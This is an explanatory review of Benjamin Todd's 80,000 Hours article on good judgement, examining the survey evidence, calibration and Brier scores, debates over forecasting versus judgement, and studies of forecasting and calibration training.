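# Benjamin Todd on good judgement and how to develop it

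## What the article claims and recommends

Benjamin Todd is a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, a charity that researches and advises people on which careers do the most good. He published *Notes on good judgement and how to develop it* on its website on 9 September 2020. He defines good judgement as "the ability to weigh complex information and reach calibrated conclusions", and argues that it is among the most valuable traits for tackling large social problems. He also thinks people can get better at it.

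80,000 Hours is part of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out what helps others most and then do it. In *#71*, a podcast episode by Wiblin, Harris and Todd (2020), Todd said the charity grew out of a talk on career choice that he and Will MacAskill gave in Oxford in early 2011. Just over twenty people came, and about six of them later made large changes to their careers. His article on judgement is also for people deciding what to work on and which skills to build. 80,000 Hours has revised the article since 2020. It now calls the foundation Open Philanthropy by its new name, Coefficient Giving, and other wording may also differ from the original.

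### Why judgement matters

Todd bases his case on how people in different lines of work find out that they are wrong, and he describes several ways they can avoid relying on judgement. A startup founder can try something, see whether it brings in revenue and adjust, so even a founder with middling judgement may arrive at a good strategy. An engineer can apply established quantitative rules, someone with plenty of data can fit a statistical model, and an anthropologist can follow standard research methods. In other fields, people can draw on traditions that hold centuries of practical experience.

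Work on existential risks, meaning threats of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, offers few such substitutes. An existential catastrophe can happen only once, so nobody can study a sample of them to see which precautions worked. Todd allows in a footnote that researchers can still gather data on risk factors, such as the number of wars or smaller disasters. The field is also new, so newcomers cannot make up for weak judgement by learning accepted methods. The difficulty extends beyond speculative causes. Even in global health, where the data are relatively good, people have long disputed the cost-effectiveness of something as simple as deworming.

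Todd also argues that people with trusted judgement can set an organisation's strategy or make large grants, and that research takes a lot of judgement too. He thought effective altruism was especially short of such people because it had a "funding overhang", meaning more money than people able to spend it well. He explained how this arose two months later in a podcast episode by Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020), *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*. Open Philanthropy began making grants on a large scale around 2016, and the number of people in the movement did not grow to match. This left a shortage of people whose work complements money: grantmakers, managers, entrepreneurs able to run something big, and to some extent researchers. He guessed that the number of people was growing by about 30% a year and that the overhang had shrunk but not disappeared.

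A few people's judgement shaped how much of effective altruism's money was spent. In 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), Todd put the movement's funding in 2019 at very roughly $416 million. About $260 million of that came from Open Philanthropy, so one foundation's staff directed more than half of the money.

Todd argues that even readers who never expect to make a grant need enough judgement to pick the right person to listen to. He also mentions an 80,000 Hours analysis of US labour statistics that ranked "judgement and decision making" first among the skills that make people employable. This adds little because, as he notes, the statisticians use the term more broadly than he does. The argument about feedback is much stronger, though scarce feedback also makes it hard to tell whose judgement is good.

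### The link to AI careers

Todd reports that good judgement usually seemed very important for the "priority paths" of 80,000 Hours, the careers the charity most wanted to draw attention to. Todd names no AI jobs in the article, but in 2020 the priority paths included technical research on AI safety and work on AI policy. In *New data suggests the leaders priorities represent the core* (May 2020), Todd said that the charity planned to put around half of its effort into the priority paths.

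Other AI work was outside the priority paths at the time. Koehler (2020), in *Ideas for high-impact careers beyond our priority paths*, listed AI hardware, information security and non-technical roles in leading AI labs among the promising options that 80,000 Hours had looked into less. The charity now puts hardware and information security in a group of AI-focused careers at the top of its list.

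The charity's later career review, *Long term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, explains why judgement matters in this work. People on that path make controversial decisions under huge uncertainty, and they could easily do harm by accident without "excellent judgement, caution, and a willingness to work with others".

### The 2020 survey

Todd also appeals to opinion inside the movement. The EA Leaders Forum was an annual meeting of a few dozen people, among them founders of organisations and major donors. In 2020 a survey for the forum included a question about which traits respondents would most like to see in new members of the community over the next five years. Todd reports these averages:

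| Trait | Average |
|---|---|
| Good judgement | 5.8 |
| Analytical intelligence | 5.1 |
| Entrepreneurial mindset | 5.0 |
| Independent thinking | 5.0 |
| Altruism | 4.6 |
| Honesty and transparency | 4.4 |
| Emotional intelligence and social skills | 4.3 |
| Work ethic and grit | 3.6 |
| Ambition | 3.3 |
| Creativity | 3.1 |

Judgement leads by 0.7, while only 0.1 separates the next three traits. It is hard to say how much that lead means, because Todd gives neither the scale nor the number of respondents, and according to 80,000 Hours the organisers had still not officially released the results in August 2021. An average of 5.8 implies a scale that runs to at least 6. Todd put attendance at the forum at about 30 in *New data suggests the leaders priorities represent the core*.

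The sample was also skewed because, as 80,000 Hours notes, the 2020 event drew a greater concentration of staff from longtermist organisations, which prioritise effects on the far future. By Todd's own argument, their work gives them little feedback, so one would expect them to value judgement highly. Critics had complained every year that the forum did not represent the wider movement. Todd replied in May 2020 with data showing that attendees' priorities among causes resembled those of the most engaged 1,000 to 2,000 members, but he did not compare their views on traits.

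Another objection is that respondents may have been rating judgement in the everyday sense, which is useful in nearly every role, so it is no surprise that it ranked first. Todd replied that the survey defined the trait in his own terms, as "weighing complex information and reaching calibrated conclusions", but he did not know how many people had absorbed the definition. His impression from conversation was that most people use the word more narrowly than dictionaries do, though perhaps still more broadly than he does.

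At least one respondent's comments support this doubt. Owen Cotton-Barratt had written a broader account, *Good judgement and its components*, in response to a question from Todd. He later said that he had something close to that account in mind when he filled in the survey, and that he did not remember paying much attention to the printed definition.

An earlier survey of leaders had a similar result to the 2020 one, and a similar weakness. In 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?*, from 2017, the most needed skill was "good calibration, wide knowledge and ability to work out what's important", with 41 mentions against 33 each for generalist research and management. That entry combines three abilities. The two surveys are fair evidence that people running these organisations wanted colleagues who think well, but only weak evidence that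 they wanted calibration in particular.

### What Todd means by judgement

Todd deliberately defines judgement narrowly, objecting that broad definitions make it a central trait almost automatically. The Cambridge Dictionary, for example, defines it as "the ability to form valuable opinions and make good decisions", and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics similarly defines it as weighing the costs and benefits of possible actions.

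In practice, Todd thinks of someone with good judgement as able to do four things:

- focus on the right questions;
- combine many pieces of weak evidence, using good rules of thumb and giving each piece its proper weight;
- resist common cognitive biases through good habits of thinking;
- come to well-calibrated conclusions.

The one-line definition of good judgement omits choosing the right questions, which is the part that forecasting research explains least.

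He then distinguishes judgement from related concepts. He describes intelligence as more like processing speed, which helps people make connections, have insights and solve well-defined problems. Intelligence helps judgement, but very bright people can be overconfident or biased and make poor decisions. Expertise helps too, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that many experts do not judge accurately. Strategic thinking means identifying priorities, making a plan and improving it over time. A good strategy can partly substitute for judgement, since a sound backup plan limits the damage from a mistaken judgement. Decision making depends on intelligence, strategy and judgement together.

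The distinction between judgement and intelligence is the least secure of these. Todd lists the psychologist Keith Stanovich's "rationality", roughly a person's ability to avoid cognitive biases, among the concepts closest to his own. He puts its correlation with intelligence at about 0.7, so the two share about half of their variance. If judgement resembles rationality in this respect, a good part of the variation in people's judgement is also shared with intelligence.

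### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

People are well calibrated when their stated confidence matches how often they are right. For example, 80% of the claims they make with 80% confidence turn out to be true. But someone can be well calibrated and still be of little use to anyone.

Two forecasters can be equally well calibrated but differ in resolution, the ability to give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. Suppose that five of ten events happen. Forecaster A gives every event a 50% chance. Forecaster B gives 80% to five events, of which four happen, and 20% to the other five, of which one happens. Both are perfectly calibrated, because the share of events that happened at each probability matches that probability. But only B has resolution, because only B's forecasts show which events to expect.

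The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures both qualities. Each forecast is a number f between 0 and 1, and each outcome o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average of (f − o)², so lower is better. A misses by 0.5 every time and scores 0.5² = 0.25. B misses by 0.2 on eight events and by 0.8 on two, and scores (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16.

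A third forecaster, C, sorts the events exactly as B does but gives 100% for the first five and 0% for the rest. C is right eight times and wrong twice, for a score of 0.20. C has the same resolution as B but scores 0.04 worse because of overconfidence. C still scores better than A, who is perfectly calibrated.

Brier's original formula adds the squared error for "it happens" to the squared error for "it does not happen", which doubles these figures to 0.50 for A, 0.32 for B and 0.40 for C. Anyone comparing scores from different studies has to check which version the researchers used.

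Read literally, "reach calibrated conclusions" in Todd's definition describes A as well as B. The requirement for resolution has to come from the other half of the definition, weighing complex information.

### The eight pieces of advice

Todd calls improving judgement an unsolved problem. He relies mainly on Luke Muehlhauser's review for Open Philanthropy of ways to improve its staff's judgement, and on Tetlock's research into forecasting. Tetlock measured accuracy by scoring people's predictions about current affairs, which let him identify the best forecasters and study their habits. What he learned went into a training programme that was tested in a randomised controlled trial. Todd reports that the training improved accuracy by around 10%. He thinks forecasting and judgement overlap enough that someone who improves at forecasting will probably judge better in general, but this is his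 own inference.

Todd first advises spending an hour or two on calibration training, in which people state their confidence in their answers and check it against the results. They state it as a number because a person might call something "likely" at 20% confidence or at 80%. Todd cites evidence that an hour of training can improve calibration, but claims only "some chance" that the improvement carries over to other domains.

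Todd next recommends practising forecasting. He suggests making predictions every year or quarter and tracking how they turn out, entering a competition with the Good Judgment Project or on the forecasting site Metaculus, or taking a training course. Research supports the training. He assumes that practice is the best way to improve at any skill. He has one reservation, which is that a team may want members who champion ideas that are probably wrong or attack a consensus that is probably right, and overconfident people may find that easier.

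The third item is a set of techniques, in two lists. Muehlhauser's contains five that have some backing in research:

- training in probabilistic reasoning, where a single hour noticeably improved forecasts in a 2016 study by Chang and colleagues;
- incentives for accuracy, such as money or the approval of peers, since people often gain more by appearing confident or loyal to their group;
- thinking of alternative hypotheses;
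- breaking a problem into parts that are easier to estimate;
- combining several people's judgements, sometimes after pushing the result closer to 0% or 100%.

In the passage Todd quotes, Muehlhauser points to studies for the first three but describes breaking problems down only as a common recommendation.

The other list is Tetlock's "ten commandments" of forecasting. Forecasters should skip questions that a rule of thumb nearly settles and questions on which elaborate models do no better than chance. They should start with the outside view, meaning how often similar things happen, and then adjust for the particular case. They should usually revise their forecasts in small steps, but occasionally in a large one. They should also argue against their own conclusions and avoid swapping a hard question for an easier one. For instance, someone asked whether tests would find polonium in Yasser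 Arafat's body may instead answer whether Israel would have been willing to assassinate him. An eleventh commandment lets forecasters judge when to override the other ten.

Fourth, Todd recommends the right mindset. Muehlhauser lists traits that go with accurate forecasting, including open-mindedness, enjoyment of mental effort and a preference for messy detail over grand theories. The list also includes general cognitive ability, which people can't adopt as an attitude. Tetlock's description of good forecasters adds humility, comfort with numbers and a belief that one can improve. This research is correlational, and Todd cites no experiment in which people deliberately adopted the mindset and became more accurate.

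Todd's fifth suggestion is to spend time with people who have good judgement. He says he has seen no research on this, but he expects it to work because others can copy such people's behaviour and get immediate feedback from them. Many people he knows told him that debating difficult questions with people who have good judgement had helped them most.

The sixth is to learn about the subject in question. Muehlhauser reports several studies in which knowledge of a field raised accuracy. He also finds plausible the common hypothesis that calibration training mainly improves calibration, while expertise improves resolution. In the example of the ten events, training would lower C's 0.20 to B's 0.16, and knowledge of the subject would move A towards B.

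Todd's seventh recommendation is to learn when not to use one's own judgement. It is based on research showing that an average of many forecasts is more accurate than most individual forecasters. Todd calls how much weight to give the average against one's own view a difficult question, and his guidance on it is his own reasoning. He suggests that people should trust themselves more on matters such as their own careers, where they know things that others do not. On broader issues, some people must keep forming their own views, or the average will have nothing to draw on. Acting on a contrarian view can still make sense when the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss.

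The eighth recommendation is to study decision making and good thinking further. Todd gives only a short reading list, which includes an interview with Tetlock, and offers no evidence about the effects of this reading.

Todd's argument starts from the scarcity of feedback, but none of the article's eight headings is about feedback. His advice supplies it in two ways. One is scoring predictions, which Tetlock insists on because following the news and writing down probabilities does not show people how wrong they were. The other is discussion, which tests a belief only against someone else's judgement rather than against events. Predictions that people can score within a quarter or a year cannot settle which precautions prevent a catastrophe that happens at most once. Todd's remedy therefore works for the problems he cares about most only if skill gained on short, checkable questions carries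 over to long, uncheckable ones.

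## Is good judgement mostly skill at forecasting?

In his article for 80,000 Hours, Todd says forecasting and good judgement are "very closely related", so he expects forecasting practice to improve judgement. Picking the right questions is the only thing he says forecasting leaves out. Other people in effective altruism think it leaves out much more. MichaelA (2022), in *Collection of definitions of "good judgement"*, collects Todd's definition and three others, all written within a year of it.

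### Broader definitions

Three weeks before Todd's article came out, Owen Cotton-Barratt posted *Good judgement and its components*, which describes good judgement as the mental processes that tend to lead to good decisions. He divides it into understanding of the world and heuristics.

Understanding lets people predict where things are heading and what different actions would change. It involves building models, knowing relevant facts and making calibrated estimates, so it includes forecasting. Heuristics are rules of thumb about what makes a decision good, without a full explanation of why. They can be general, such as "avoid doing sketchy things", or specific, such as giving a lot of weight to coding tests when hiring programmers. Cotton-Barratt thinks people need both understanding and heuristics. Heuristics are a poor guide to situations unlike any in the past, but nobody can calculate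 all the consequences of an action.

He adds a further skill, meta-level judgement, which means deciding how much weight each perspective deserves. His example is an advert that should make a good impression and bring in users but contains a minor inaccuracy, which the company could avoid only with much more awkward wording. Whoever decides whether to publish it might consult:

- the heuristic "don't lie";
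- the heuristic "have snappy adverts";
- a gut prediction of what will happen;
- an explicit model in a spreadsheet;
- the advice of their partner;
- the advice of a professional marketer.

A skilled forecaster would have a better gut prediction and a better spreadsheet, and could check what the marketer expects. But if both predictions and the marketer favour publishing while the partner is uneasy, the forecaster still has to decide how much "don't lie" should count against a forecast of more users. Cotton-Barratt thinks people usually settle this by weighting the perspectives, sometimes letting one dominate. Knowledge and experience can inform the weights, since marketers ought to understand adverts and the partner may have a good record in tricky situations. But he thinks the choice of weights is almost always a heuristic too. People could model how far to trust each perspective, but they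 have limited time and must stop modelling at some point.

A good enough forecast could in principle replace the rule against lying if the person accepts the rule only because experience shows that customers find out and lose trust, but not if they think lying is wrong whatever the consequences.

Linch (2020) asked *How can good generalist judgment be differentiated from skill at forecasting?* on a forum for effective altruists and later posted an answer. Linch divides good judgement into forming good enough models of the world, given practical limits, and using them to make good decisions. Forecasting is directly relevant only to forming the models, though some general skills probably help with both.

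Linch thinks forecasting misses a good deal even as a test of someone's models. A group may need more models than one person can hold, so its members may do better to specialise than to each aim for the most accurate overall view. Moderate accuracy on an important question does more good than the world's best Brier score on a useless one. In science and startups, being right where others are wrong is often worth more than being right about everything they already have right.

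In reply to Linch, Stefan Schubert similarly distinguished knowledge, which forecasting is about, from decision making. Another user, rorty, mentioned the book *Prediction Machines*, in which Agrawal and colleagues treat prediction and judgement as separate parts of a decision. They use "judgment" for the weighing of trade-offs that remains after a forecast is made.

The earliest of the four definitions is by Buck Shlegeris (2019), in *Thoughts on doing good through non-standard EA career pathways*. He was writing for people considering careers outside the top suggestions of 80,000 Hours, who have fewer people to advise them and so depend more on their own judgement. He looks for people who can:

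- spot the important questions;
- make good quick guesses and notice when evidence is misleading;
- tell how the world works and which plans are likely to succeed;
- recognise when they are out of their depth, and know whom to ask and whom to trust.

Shlegeris gives the example of a software engineer considering a job in secure cloud computing. Shlegeris thought the technology might help reduce risks from AI, and he wanted someone to follow the field and work out which developments mattered. But he could also imagine the engineer becoming absorbed in whatever subproblem the employer assigned and achieving nothing useful. An engineer could make this mistake despite being very good at forecasting progress on the subproblem.

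One reader suggested to him that a forecasting platform such as Metaculus would exercise all four abilities. This is partly true even of the first, spotting important questions. Shlegeris's definition of it includes finding the considerations that matter most within a topic, which forecasters have to do whenever they break a problem down. They get less practice at choosing the topic, because someone else has usually written the question.

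Some of the disagreement is only about what counts as good judgement. A user called weeatquince told Linch that forecasting was perhaps 1% of good judgement, and listed nearly forty other aspects, from brainstorming to understanding statistics. Linch replied that more than a dozen of them seemed closer to forecasting than not, including good intuition, self-awareness and knowing whom to trust. Todd thought many of the items belonged under intelligence, strategy or decision making instead. Weeatquince then agreed that Todd's breakdown was better and said the list had taken "a very very broad view of judgment", so the 1% estimate mostly reflects that breadth.

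### Objections to Todd's emphasis

When Todd announced his article on the forum, Khorton said that almost everything in it was specific to forecasting, and asked whether he thought judgement was mainly forecasting or whether this was just the part he felt able to advise on. Todd replied that it was a bit of both. He thought judgement and forecasting were "pretty close", and he had reasonable evidence that people can improve their calibration and forecasting but was less confident about other ways to improve judgement. He edited the article to make this clearer.

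The evidence is a good reason to recommend forecasting first, but it doesn't show that forecasting makes up most of judgement. Forecasts are easy to score, so researchers were likely to have more evidence about forecasting than about choosing a research topic. Another reader doubted that most respondents to the 2020 leaders' survey would call forecasting and good judgement very closely related. Todd disagreed and cited Muehlhauser's review for Open Philanthropy, which treats them as very closely related. Since Todd's article already relied mainly on that review, citing it again adds little independent support for his view.

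Cotton-Barratt objected to the word "calibrated". He wrote that, taken literally, it seemed nearly unrelated to being right more often, which was much more of what he cared about. He has a point, since forecaster A in the earlier example was perfectly calibrated, but A's forecasts didn't show which events to expect.

Scott Alexander had already wondered in *The General Factor Of Correctness* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) whether some people are right more often for reasons beyond being good with probabilities. He imagined Alice and Bob, who have the same information about the Greek economy. Alice puts the chance that it will implode at 90% and Bob at 10%. Most people would say that they disagree, not that one of them is miscalibrated. Both could be well calibrated, because calibration is measured across all of a person's forecasts and cannot show who is right about Greece.

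This is a problem for Todd's wording more than for his reliance on forecasting, because Brier scores reward resolution too.

### Predicting events and choosing actions

A third reader defended a much stronger claim than Todd's. They granted that judgement is broader than the forecasting Tetlock studies, but argued that all of it except basic values is prediction in some sense. The argument assumes consequentialism, the view that only consequences make actions good or bad. On that view, people who share the same values will choose better actions if they can better predict what those actions will cause.

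A standard formula from decision theory shows why this is plausible. The expected value of an action a is

EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome if one takes the action, and V(o) is how good that outcome would be. The best action is the one with the highest total. Values supply V and predictions supply P, so someone who had both for every possible action would need nothing else.

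The reader treated the supposed exceptions the same way. They argued that picking the right questions is a higher-level use of "Fermi-izing", or splitting a hard problem into parts that one can estimate. They also argued that deciding which forecasting errors are more acceptable amounts to planning to withstand catastrophe, which a good forecaster would do anyway.

But the predictions in the formula differ from those in a forecasting tournament, where people give probabilities for future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. Tournament forecasters usually have no influence over the events. Someone making a decision needs to know how much difference each option would make, which depends partly on what would happen without it.

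Suppose that a foundation can fund project X or project Y, and that success would be equally valuable in either case. Two advisers give these chances of success:

| | Adviser 1 | Adviser 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X with the grant | 80% | 80% |
| X without the grant | 75% | 20% |
| Y with the grant | 40% | 40% |
| Y without the grant | 10% | 10% |

Adviser 1 thinks the grant would raise X's chances by 5 percentage points and Y's by 30, and recommends Y. Adviser 2 thinks it would raise X's chances by 60 points, and recommends X. If the foundation funds X, it will see how X does with the grant and how Y does without it. The advisers gave the same probabilities for both outcomes, so they will get identical Brier scores whatever happens, even though they gave opposite advice. They disagreed about how X would do without the grant, which nobody will observe.

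The reader accepted this limitation. People can never calibrate such predictions as well as tournament forecasts, the reader wrote, because they care about the difference between their choice and the best alternative. The reader added, "But it's still forecasting." That may be so, but much of it is a kind of forecasting that tournaments don't score. The argument supports the idea that judgement consists largely of prediction, but gives much less reason to treat a good tournament record as proof of good judgement.

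Heuristics are also hard to check. A reader of Cotton-Barratt's post argued that people usually need to understand why a heuristic works, because they never see what would have happened if they had ignored it on a particular occasion. Cotton-Barratt replied that people use too many heuristics to understand each one, and mostly use them without noticing. He trusts "avoid doing sketchy things" more than his own partial explanation of why it works, but he would trust a heuristic less if he had looked for a plausible mechanism and found none.

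Brier scores can also give little weight to errors that matter a great deal to a decision. Suppose a disaster has a 5% chance of happening and a forecaster puts it at 1%. On average, this adds only (0.05 − 0.01)² = 0.0016 to the forecaster's score on that question. But if the disaster would cost 100 and a precaution that prevents it costs 3, the precaution is worth buying, because the expected loss without it is 5. Someone relying on the forecast would put the expected loss at 1 and decide not to buy it.

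The formula also takes the list of possible actions as given, but someone has to think of them. Some questions that matter to decisions aren't about future events. MichaelStJules gave Linch the examples of consciousness, physics and ethics. He noted that one could forecast what experts will eventually say about these, but experts can be wrong.

### Do good forecasters make better decisions?

Researchers could directly test whether better forecasters make better choices by having people with known forecasting tournament scores make many decisions of one kind. They would have to allow for intelligence and subject knowledge, which could improve both forecasts and decisions. They would also need to find out what the rejected options would have led to. For example, a foundation could ask forecasters to rank grant applications by how much difference the money would make, then choose by lottery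 which to fund. Comparing funded and unfunded projects would show which forecasters had best identified the grants that made the most difference. In a simulation, researchers could replay the same situation with a different choice.

The closest published study is *How generalizable is good judgment?* (2017), by Mellers, Baker, Tetlock and colleagues. It tested whether people who predict events accurately also do well by other standards of judgement. The researchers studied superforecasters, the top 2% of participants each year in a series of tournaments sponsored by the research arm of the US intelligence community. They compared them with less accurate forecasters from the same tournaments and with undergraduates who had never made forecasts. The first of two online surveys had 173 superforecasters, 75 regular forecasters and 92 undergraduates. The second had 67, 90 and 186 respectively.

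One task tested consistency and discrimination, which researchers can measure without correct answers. Participants read statements, such as that it is "likely" that China will seize a certain shoal, and gave the probability they thought the phrase expressed. They were consistent if they gave "likely" much the same probability whatever the event, and discriminating if they put "almost certain" and "almost impossible" far apart.

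Other tasks tested whether participants reasoned in line with the rules of probability, and two of these asked for a decision. In one, a doctor must choose between two tests for a patient who has an 80% chance of one disease and a 20% chance of another. The doctor will then treat whichever disease looks more likely. The first test is positive for 90% of patients with the likelier disease and 20% of those without it. The second is positive for 90% of patients with the less likely disease and 10% of those without it. With no test, the doctor would treat the right disease 80% of the time. The first test raises this to 88% and the second to 90%. The first is still tempting because it will probably confirm what the doctor already suspects. The other decision was whether to order a scan that could not change the treatment.

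Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters matched or beat both other groups on consistency, discrimination and coherence with the rules of probability. They concluded that good judgement may be more unified than researchers had thought. The medical questions are particularly interesting because they test the second half of Linch's definition in its simplest form, where people have a model and only need to act on it sensibly.

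This is some support for Todd, but the test was lenient, because the researchers had predicted only that superforecasters would do at least as well as the others, so a tie counted as a success. The groups also differed in more than forecasting skill. Earlier research had found superforecasters more intelligent and open-minded than the average forecaster. The superforecasters had also worked in elite teams, whereas the regular forecasters had worked alone and had no training in probabilistic reasoning. The medical questions supplied all the options and probabilities, so participants didn't have to think of a third test or weigh a colleague's advice against a rule. The researchers did not study participants' real decisions. And because the superforecasters were already excellent at forecasting, the comparison cannot show whether practice would give anyone else the same advantage.

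## Can training improve judgement?

Todd relies mainly on *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* (2016), Muehlhauser's review of research on forecasting without good models or much data. Muehlhauser called the literature "relatively thin" and warned that he had only skimmed the studies and had not thoroughly evaluated the evidence for each piece of advice. He was most impressed by calibration training and by one large experiment on teaching people to forecast.

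### The forecasting experiment

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) describe the experiment in *Developing expert political judgment*. They belonged to the Good Judgment Project, the team that Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led in the US intelligence tournaments. The four tournaments took place between September 2011 and May 2015, and each lasted eight to ten months. Every year volunteers chose which to forecast from 100 to 150 questions about world affairs, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. They could revise their forecasts until the answer was known.

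The researchers randomly assigned new volunteers to receive training or none. The training took about an hour at most. In the first year there were two versions. One taught probabilistic reasoning, including how to start from the frequency of similar events, average several estimates and watch for common biases. The other taught people to question their assumptions and imagine best and worst cases, much as intelligence agencies already trained their analysts to do. The researchers later merged the two and added lessons on politics.

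The scores below use Brier's original formula, so someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.50.

| Tournament | Untrained (people) | Trained (people) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12, probability training | 0.42 (152) | 0.38 (119) | 10% |
| 2011–12, scenario training | 0.42 (152) | 0.38 (113) | 11% |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 (194) | 0.34 (205) | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 (116) | 0.32 (97) | 6% |
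| 2014–15 | 0.38 (131) | 0.35 (102) | 7% |

All these gains were statistically significant. This is good evidence that a short course can make people more accurate on questions of this kind. However, Todd's figure of around 10% is closer to the gains in the first two years than in the last two.

Despite random assignment, the groups may not have been comparable, because Chang and colleagues counted only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year. If the training put off less committed volunteers, those who remained would look better than the untrained group even if they had learned nothing. Two quite different courses also gave almost the same gain in the first year, which is odd. Perhaps both taught something useful, but some of the benefit may have come from prompting people to take the task more seriously. Trained forecasters made 1.58 forecasts per question that year and untrained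 ones 1.35, and the researchers attributed part of the gain to this difference.

In the fourth year, the researchers asked trained forecasters to tick which lessons they had used for each forecast they explained. The lesson on comparison classes, or sets of similar past cases, had the clearest link to accuracy. Forecasts that relied on it averaged a score of 0.17 (lower is better), against 0.26 for the next-best lessons and 0.49 for the untrained group's explained forecasts. This fits Tetlock's advice to start with the outside view. But forecasters chose both the questions and the lessons, and comparison classes may be easier to find for easy questions. Such figures can be very misleading, since forecasts linked to the lesson on post-mortems averaged 1.04, probably because people hold post-mortems after getting something wrong.

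### How long the gains last

Todd says the effect of the training lasts for several years. Trained forecasters beat untrained ones in all four tournaments, but the tournaments didn't follow one set of people who had trained once. Returning volunteers stayed in their original group, but the researchers revised the training every year and new volunteers kept joining. In the fourth year, 88 of the 102 trained forecasters and 119 of the 131 untrained ones were new, so that year's gain provides very little evidence about what people remembered from earlier training.

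The results for new forecasters alone are also less certain. They improved by 10% in the second year, 3% in the third and 7% in the fourth, but none of these gains was significant at the usual 5% level. The groups were small and the differences all favoured training, so this is no reason to think the training failed. Returning forecasters improved more, by 13% in the second year and 9% in the third. Repeated training may explain this, or those who chose to return may have been the ones who benefited most from the training.

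The evidence is better for an effect that lasts about a year. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts from the first three tournaments and found that an hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year. They contrast this with older studies in which people practised for much longer, in one case for 22 hour-long sessions, but the benefit faded and carried over only partly to other tasks.

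Training halved these forecasters' overconfidence, but even without training they were only about 3 percentage points too confident overall. If that gap had been the same for every forecast, closing it would have improved the Brier score by 2 × 0.03² = 0.0018, whereas training improved it by 0.04 in the first year. The gap was wider for the most confident forecasts, so better calibration improved the score by somewhat more than this. Even so, most of the gain probably came from better resolution, which practice at stating one's confidence may do little to improve.

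### Practice and mindset

Todd assumes that practice is the best way to improve at forecasting, but Chang and colleagues found no significant gain from a previous year's experience alone. In the second tournament, untrained veterans scored 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers. In the third, the veterans scored 0.36 and the newcomers 0.33. The veterans had spent most of a year making predictions and could see their scores and ranking, which is close to what Todd recommends.

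In the tournament's first three years, people who made more forecasts per question were more accurate, which Chang and colleagues took as a sign that concentrated practice works. A simpler explanation is that the tournament scored each forecast for every day it stood, so anyone who updated when news arrived would score better on that question, whether or not they became a better forecaster. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* lists 15 factors associated with good forecasting, in rough order of importance and confidence. Making more predictions on the same question comes second, the hour of training seventh and practice last.

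The evidence on mindset is mixed and correlational. Chang and colleagues found that neither grit nor actively open-minded thinking (a willingness to weigh evidence fairly even when it goes against one's own beliefs) significantly predicted accuracy, whereas cognitive ability did in all four years. But AI Impacts also summarises a 2015 analysis by Barbara Mellers and others in which open-mindedness contributed to accuracy, along with intelligence, knowledge of politics and working in a team. The results may differ because the 2015 analysis covered the first two years and included people in teams, while Chang and colleagues studied people forecasting alone.

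After the first year, Chang and colleagues found no significant sign that training helped cleverer forecasters more or less than others.

### How the calibration app works

Todd recommends the app Calibrate Your Judgment for calibration training. It came out of Muehlhauser's project at Open Philanthropy, which developed it with the website ClearerThinking. Users answer questions on trivia, simple maths, politics and other subjects, and state how confident they are. The app scores each answer immediately and plots how often the user is right at each level of confidence.

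Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, reports that the usual scoring rules confused the people who tested the app. Under one common version, a user can gain points after giving the right answer only a 30% chance. Under a plain logarithmic rule, a user who is certain and wrong loses an infinite number of points. Greenberg wanted users to gain points when they were right, lose them when they were wrong, and score zero for a pure guess. He also wanted them to get their best average score by stating their real confidence.

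His answer is what he calls the "Practical" rule. Users can claim at most 99% confidence and earn at most 10 points. For a question with two possible answers and a stated confidence p, the points are

right: 10 × ln(2p) / ln(1.98)

wrong: 10 × ln(2(1 − p)) / ln(1.98)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Dividing by ln(1.98) sets the reward for a correct answer at 99% to exactly 10. The last column below shows the average score of someone who is right 60% of the time.

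| Stated confidence | Points if right | Points if wrong | Average if right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 2.7 | −3.3 | +0.3 |
| 80% | 6.9 | −13.4 | −1.2 |
| 90% | 8.6 | −23.6 | −4.3 |
| 99% | 10 | −57.3 | −16.9 |

This person does best by saying 60%. But if they say 80%, they still gain 6.9 points on six questions out of ten, so most individual scores encourage their overconfidence. They have to learn from the large losses on the other four or from their results over many questions.

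The app also asks for ranges, such as a lower and upper limit for the number of trees in the United States. Greenberg scored these using different rules, which don't guarantee that honest answers get the best score, because the rules that do seemed unintuitive to users. He hoped people would learn faster from scores they could understand within seconds. This was speculation, as his user testing checked whether the scores made sense to people, not whether their calibration improved.

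### Does calibration training work?

Muehlhauser was enthusiastic about calibration training partly because of an online class run by Hubbard Decision Research, a firm that sells the training. Two other participants began grossly overconfident and were perfectly calibrated by the final set of questions. He also reported founder Doug Hubbard's claim that 80% of the people he trained became perfectly calibrated on trivia after a few hours. Hubbard also cited a non-randomised controlled trial as evidence that the training predicted success with real forecasts.

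Kelly and Mandel independently tested Hubbard's course in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024). They gave 70 Canadian intelligence analysts two sets of questions about the populations of large cities, one before the course and one after. In each set, the analysts judged whether 20 statements were true or false and rated their confidence in each answer. For another 20 questions, they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the right number. The course took three or four hours and included several rounds of practice with feedback. It also taught people to assume their first answer was wrong and think of reasons why, and to start with extremely wide ranges.

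The analysts became less confident on both tasks, which was an improvement only on the ranges. Their 90% ranges contained the right number only about 56% of the time over the two tests, and the training significantly reduced this overconfidence. On the true-or-false questions, they were right about 78% of the time but only about 66% confident on average, and the training made them significantly more underconfident. Their calibration on these questions also got worse, though not significantly.

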